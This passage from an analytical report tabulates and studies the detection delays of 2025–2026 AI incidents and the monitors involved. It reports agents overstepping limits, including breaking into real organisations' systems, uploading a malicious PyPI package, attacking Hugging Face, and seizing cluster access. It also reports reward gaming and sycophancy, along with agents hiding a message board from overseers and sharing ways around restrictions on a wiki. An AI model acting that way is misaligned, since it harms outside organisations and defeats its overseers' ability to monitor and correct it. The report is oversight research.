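The table lists eight cases from 2025 and 2026 for which developers, researchers or news outlets have published both a start and a discovery date, at least to the month. A ninth row gives the latency of a routine monitor. Most of the dates for the Claude models come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and two later posts by the company, and a letter from a US congressman, Casar (2026), places one incident in June. OpenAI's technical report dates the message board case and the Hugging Face attack, and its 2025 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* dates the GPT-4o case. Press reports date the wiki case. The delay is a range where only the month is public.

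| Case | First known misbehaviour | Found | Delay | Who found it | What prompted the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users after an update | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 2 to 3 days | OpenAI and users | Watch on a new release |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 in a security test | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 8 months | Anthropic | Gathering transcripts for an outside investigation |
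| Claude Mythos Preview games its training | February 2026 | February 2026 | about 3 days at most | Anthropic | Watch on the training run |
| Earliest of three other Claude test incidents | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks | Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July |
| Internal Claude research model in a test | June 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 3 to 8 weeks | Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July |
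| OpenAI agents' hidden message board | 12 May 2026 | late May, then 19 July 2026 | 2 or 10 weeks | OpenAI | A team's observation, then an automated alert |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | by 16 July; traced to OpenAI on 20 July | at most 5 days; 9 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face's own response, then OpenAI's alert |
| OpenAI agents post on a public wiki | May 2026 | late August 2026 | 12 to 17 weeks | Outside researchers | Their own search of the web |
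| Sessions flagged by OpenAI's coding-agent monitor | varies | within 30 minutes of the session's end | rest of the session plus up to 30 minutes | Automated monitor | Routine review |

Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents in security tests, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. The table omits them because Bloomberg's account gives no start or detection dates. It also omits the Claude incident that involved Mythos 5 because Anthropic's report of 30 July does not date that incident separately.

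Some of these delays are much longer than the misbehaviour itself. Each run in the four Claude test incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, according to a later assessment by Anthropic. Each run had ended before anyone looked, so the months in the table measure how long the evidence in the logs went unread and how long Anthropic remained unaware that its models could behave like this.

### Tests that reached the real internet

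In the four Claude incidents, the models were supposed to break into simulated computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A configuration error left the tests connected to the internet, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic began to review its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. The evidence had gone unread for up to 16 weeks.

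Until then, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reviewing a sample usually reveals common problems but can easily miss rare ones. Six of the 141,006 runs contained an incident, or about one in 23,500. A flawless review of a random 1% of the runs would have had a 6% chance of finding at least one of the six, and a review of 10% would have had a 47% chance.

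The July review missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. The AI agent used to search for relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these tests in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found the incident among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of these (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the flagged ones. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. By Anthropic's account, all four were already known when the wider search began, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search was needed to find them.

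A search that finds all four known cases could still have a detection probability as low as 47%, at the 95% confidence level. The true figure could be lower if the designers tuned the search to the cases they knew. Both searches looked for signs of internet access, so they provide little evidence about misbehaviour that leaves no such signs.

During the incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it, but the removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic's test. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

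Anthropic later tried several monitors on the transcripts. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI case because it treated the environment as a simulation on the basis of that reasoning. Running that monitor weekly would probably have missed the case every time, as with the problems for which p is close to zero in the mixture models.

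### When the clock starts and stops

OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face incident shows how much the delay depends on which events count as the start and as detection. Agents wrote their first unexpected file, which contained no message, to a shared server on 20 April. An agent left the first request for help there on 12 May. Agents reached the internet through the server on 26 May, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Any of these dates could count as the start, and there are at least three candidates for the moment of detection. The table gives the delay in days for each combination.

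| Start | A team sees the behaviour, about 26 May | Alert of 27 June | Alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| First file, 20 April | 36 | 68 | 90 |
| First message, 12 May | 14 | 46 | 68 |
| First internet access through the server, 26 May | about 0 | 32 | 54 |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11 July | – | – | 8 |

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, dates the incident to 11 July. That date is reasonable for the harm to Hugging Face, but using it to estimate how long the behaviour went undetected gives eight days instead of two or three months.

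OpenAI also took longer to stop the behaviour than to notice it. In late May, a team there saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a security test whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The board disappeared for a few days in July after engineers rebuilt the server. Counting to the first observation, the behaviour went undetected for two weeks, and almost eight more passed before OpenAI stopped the tests. More frequent checks would have done little to help, because OpenAI had already seen the behaviour twice.

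On 19 July, responders received an alert at 12:03 UTC and began to stop the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied that day, responders would have paused the tests at about 12:35, more than three hours before the agents took control of a machine in the cluster.

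OpenAI's monitors for the models' reasoning did not run on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been at least nine days before the alert of 19 July. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

### A case that outsiders found

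According to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, the researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the wiki case on the open web in late August while searching for signs of unauthorised agent activity. Over about two months, agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DSEwiki, a German site for programmers, and used it to exchange ways around OpenAI's restrictions. That is roughly 250 edits a day. The site had received about 20 edits in total over the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

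Almost any alarm on the number of edits would have gone off on the first day. Someone did notice the posts, since moderation began to remove them and the agents then set up backup pages. As with the PyPI package, removing the content did not reveal its source. The researchers had to infer the source from account names that mentioned OpenAI and from traffic through a cloud service that the company uses. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, the day after the researchers' report came out.

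The delay of 12 to 17 weeks is the time until outsiders found the activity. OpenAI had known about it for some weeks by early September, according to Reuters reporting relayed by The Next Web, so the company's own detection delay was shorter by an unknown amount. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that it had regarded the wiki incident as similar to misalignment it had already described publicly, and that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The other delays in the table could also be too long, because the companies involved may have known earlier than the recorded dates. In his letter, Casar complains that Anthropic had not answered when asked whether anyone noticed unusual activity in its tests before 23 July.

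The Next Web concludes that the two companies have found breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, and "not once by automated detection". OpenAI's timeline contradicts this, since automated alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July led responders to the agents' activity. The claim is correct for the wiki and the Claude incidents, where no standing monitor raised an alarm.

### Quick detections

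The GPT-4o update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April 2025, concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable, and began withdrawing the update on Monday. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT at the time, and any of them could notice the flattery in ordinary conversation. Before the release, some expert testers had told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

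Developers can also monitor training runs closely. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and piling up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from a version that had not yet learned these habits, so they had gone undetected for at most about three days. By contrast, Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat in training until late in the run.

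The shortest published delay is for the coding agents that OpenAI's employees use. Shapiro's *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the full record of each session and rates it within 30 minutes after the session ends. It reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months. Roughly 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered an alert at the highest level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported on their own.

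The 30 minutes start when the session ends, so if an agent works for ten hours and misbehaves from the end of the first hour, it can go undetected for nine and a half hours. OpenAI also doesn't know how many cases the monitor misses, and the monitor doesn't cover a little under 0.1% of the traffic. If there were 30 million sessions, nearly 30,000 could be unmonitored, far more than the number of alerts.

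As in Felicia and colleagues' benchmark, the monitor's delay covers only the cases it flags. A table of delays can include the cases it misses only if somebody finds them another way, perhaps months later.

### Eleven months without classifiers

The longest delay on record at either company involved a failed monitor, so it is not in the table. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, automated filters that check conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covers a risk report Anthropic published in August 2026, reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with the models. About 50,000 people had access in that time and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use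 caused the gap by switching off both the blocking and the logging.

If misuse or misbehaviour had begun on these platforms at a random moment during the gap, the classifiers would have come back five and a half months later on average. They would then have covered only new conversations. Because the logs were missing, finding older cases required going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic went back and used Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything that people had typed during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate tests, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, though this conclusion depends on how well Claude Sonnet 5 recognises harmful requests.

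The gap also undermined Anthropic's February 2026 safety assessment, which rated the risk from its models as "very low" while the gap was still open. Anthropic has since corrected the rating to "low" and believes the discovery makes it more likely that other problems of this kind remain undiscovered.

In a second case on the same platforms, people rather than models misbehaved. A few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, and this access remained possible for several weeks until an outsider reported it in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nearly all of the exposure came before detection, whereas in OpenAI's case most of it came after the first observation.

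### One disclosure behind several finds

Anthropic's four detections all resulted from OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. The disclosure prompted a review that found three incidents. Those incidents led to METR's investigation, and the fourth was found while transcripts were being gathered for it. If OpenAI had made its disclosure a month later, all four delays would probably have been about a month longer, so together they provide little more evidence than a single case about how long misbehaviour goes undetected.

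The four incidents also began from a common cause. All of them took place in tests from one outside partner, Irregular Security, which also oversaw the tests behind the incidents at Google and Meta. OpenAI disclosed an incident from Irregular's tests too. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, told Bloomberg that human error had left the tests' isolation misconfigured. Adding the Google and Meta incidents to the table would therefore add little independent evidence.

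The two OpenAI rows, on the message board and the attack, describe stages of one incident. Counting linked rows together, the table contains about five independent cases: the GPT-4o update, the Mythos Preview training run, the Claude tests, the Hugging Face incident and the wiki.

In the few recorded cases, one-off reviews or outsiders found the problems that had lasted for months, while close monitoring of a release or training run ended others within days. This pattern fits the earlier calculation for irregular gaps, in which one long gap accounts for most of the average delay. It does not prove that routine monitoring would have shortened the long cases. Developers may watch most closely for the problems that are easiest to see, and even a dedicated search can miss a case, as the July review did.

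### Cases that the record leaves out

A list of discovered cases makes undetected times look shorter than they are. An episode that began on 1 June 2026 can appear in a list compiled on 7 October only if it was detected within 128 days. Episodes from the same month that take longer to detect have not been discovered yet. This effect, known as *right truncation*, is stronger when a larger share of the episodes is recent.

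For example, suppose that undetected times are exponential with a mean of 12 months and that episodes began at an even rate over the past 12 months. Only 37% of the episodes would have been detected by now, with a mean delay of 3.4 months, less than a third of the true mean. Correcting for this bias requires knowing the shape of the distribution, which is what the delays were meant to help estimate. Some episodes may also never be detected, and their number cannot be determined from a list of recorded cases.

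Selective publication also distorts the record. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Twenty-one come from documents that Anthropic publishes with its models, and 18 come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating. A count by company would mostly measure how much each company publishes. METR grades the incidents by how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived, so the collection shows more about the kinds of misbehaviour than about their duration.

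None of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, an agent that did erase its traces would be less likely to appear in the collection, and METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

Collections can also count one event several times. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is the first of three entries on that incident in the OECD's AI monitor, with others from 28 July and 6 August. When the operator is unknown, investigators have no internal logs to date the onset. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, which publishes agent activity found on the public internet, includes a possible case in which both the model and its operator are unknown.

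### Too few cases to measure a tail

Whether undetected times have an infinite mean depends on the tail exponent α. Suppose that delays above a threshold m follow a power law, so that the chance of exceeding t is (m/t)^α. The logarithm ln(t/m) then has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The usual estimate of α from k delays t₁, …, tₖ above the threshold is

k / Σ ln(tᵢ/m),

and its relative standard error is about 1/√k. With five delays the error is 45%, and reducing it to 10% takes 100. Only delays above the threshold count, so the whole record would have to be larger than that.

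Five delays in the table exceed 30 days. They are 212, 102, 100, 68 and 38 days, using the middle of each range and 19 July as the detection date for the message board. The formula gives an exponent of 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.88. The mean undetected time is infinite at the lower end of this interval and finite at the upper end. Raising the threshold to 60 days removes one case and increases the estimate to 1.65, with an interval from 0.45 to 3.6.

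These intervals are too narrow because they treat the five delays as independent, although three of them come from Anthropic's linked reviews. The five delays are about four times as probable under an exponential distribution for the time beyond 30 days as under the fitted power law. This is weak evidence against a power law, and right truncation also makes the exponential fit better by removing the longest delays. If the true exponent were 1.5, it would take about 36 independent delays above the threshold to show with reasonable confidence that the mean is finite.

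Other fields have far larger records. In *M-Trends 2025*, the security company Mandiant reported that intruders in the computer systems it investigated in 2024 had gone undetected for a median of 11 days, down from 416 days in 2011. Better monitoring probably explains part of the fall, and the spread of ransomware explains another part, because attackers who demand a ransom announce themselves. The 2024 median was 10 days when the victim discovered the intrusion, 26 when an outsider did, and 5 when the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom. Fraud by employees goes undetected for much longer. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in its 2024 *Report to the Nations*, found a median of 12 months across 1,921 cases, 43% of which came to light through a tip. The median for the eight AI cases, about 53 days, falls between those for intrusions and employee fraud, though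 adding or removing a few quick detections would change it greatly.
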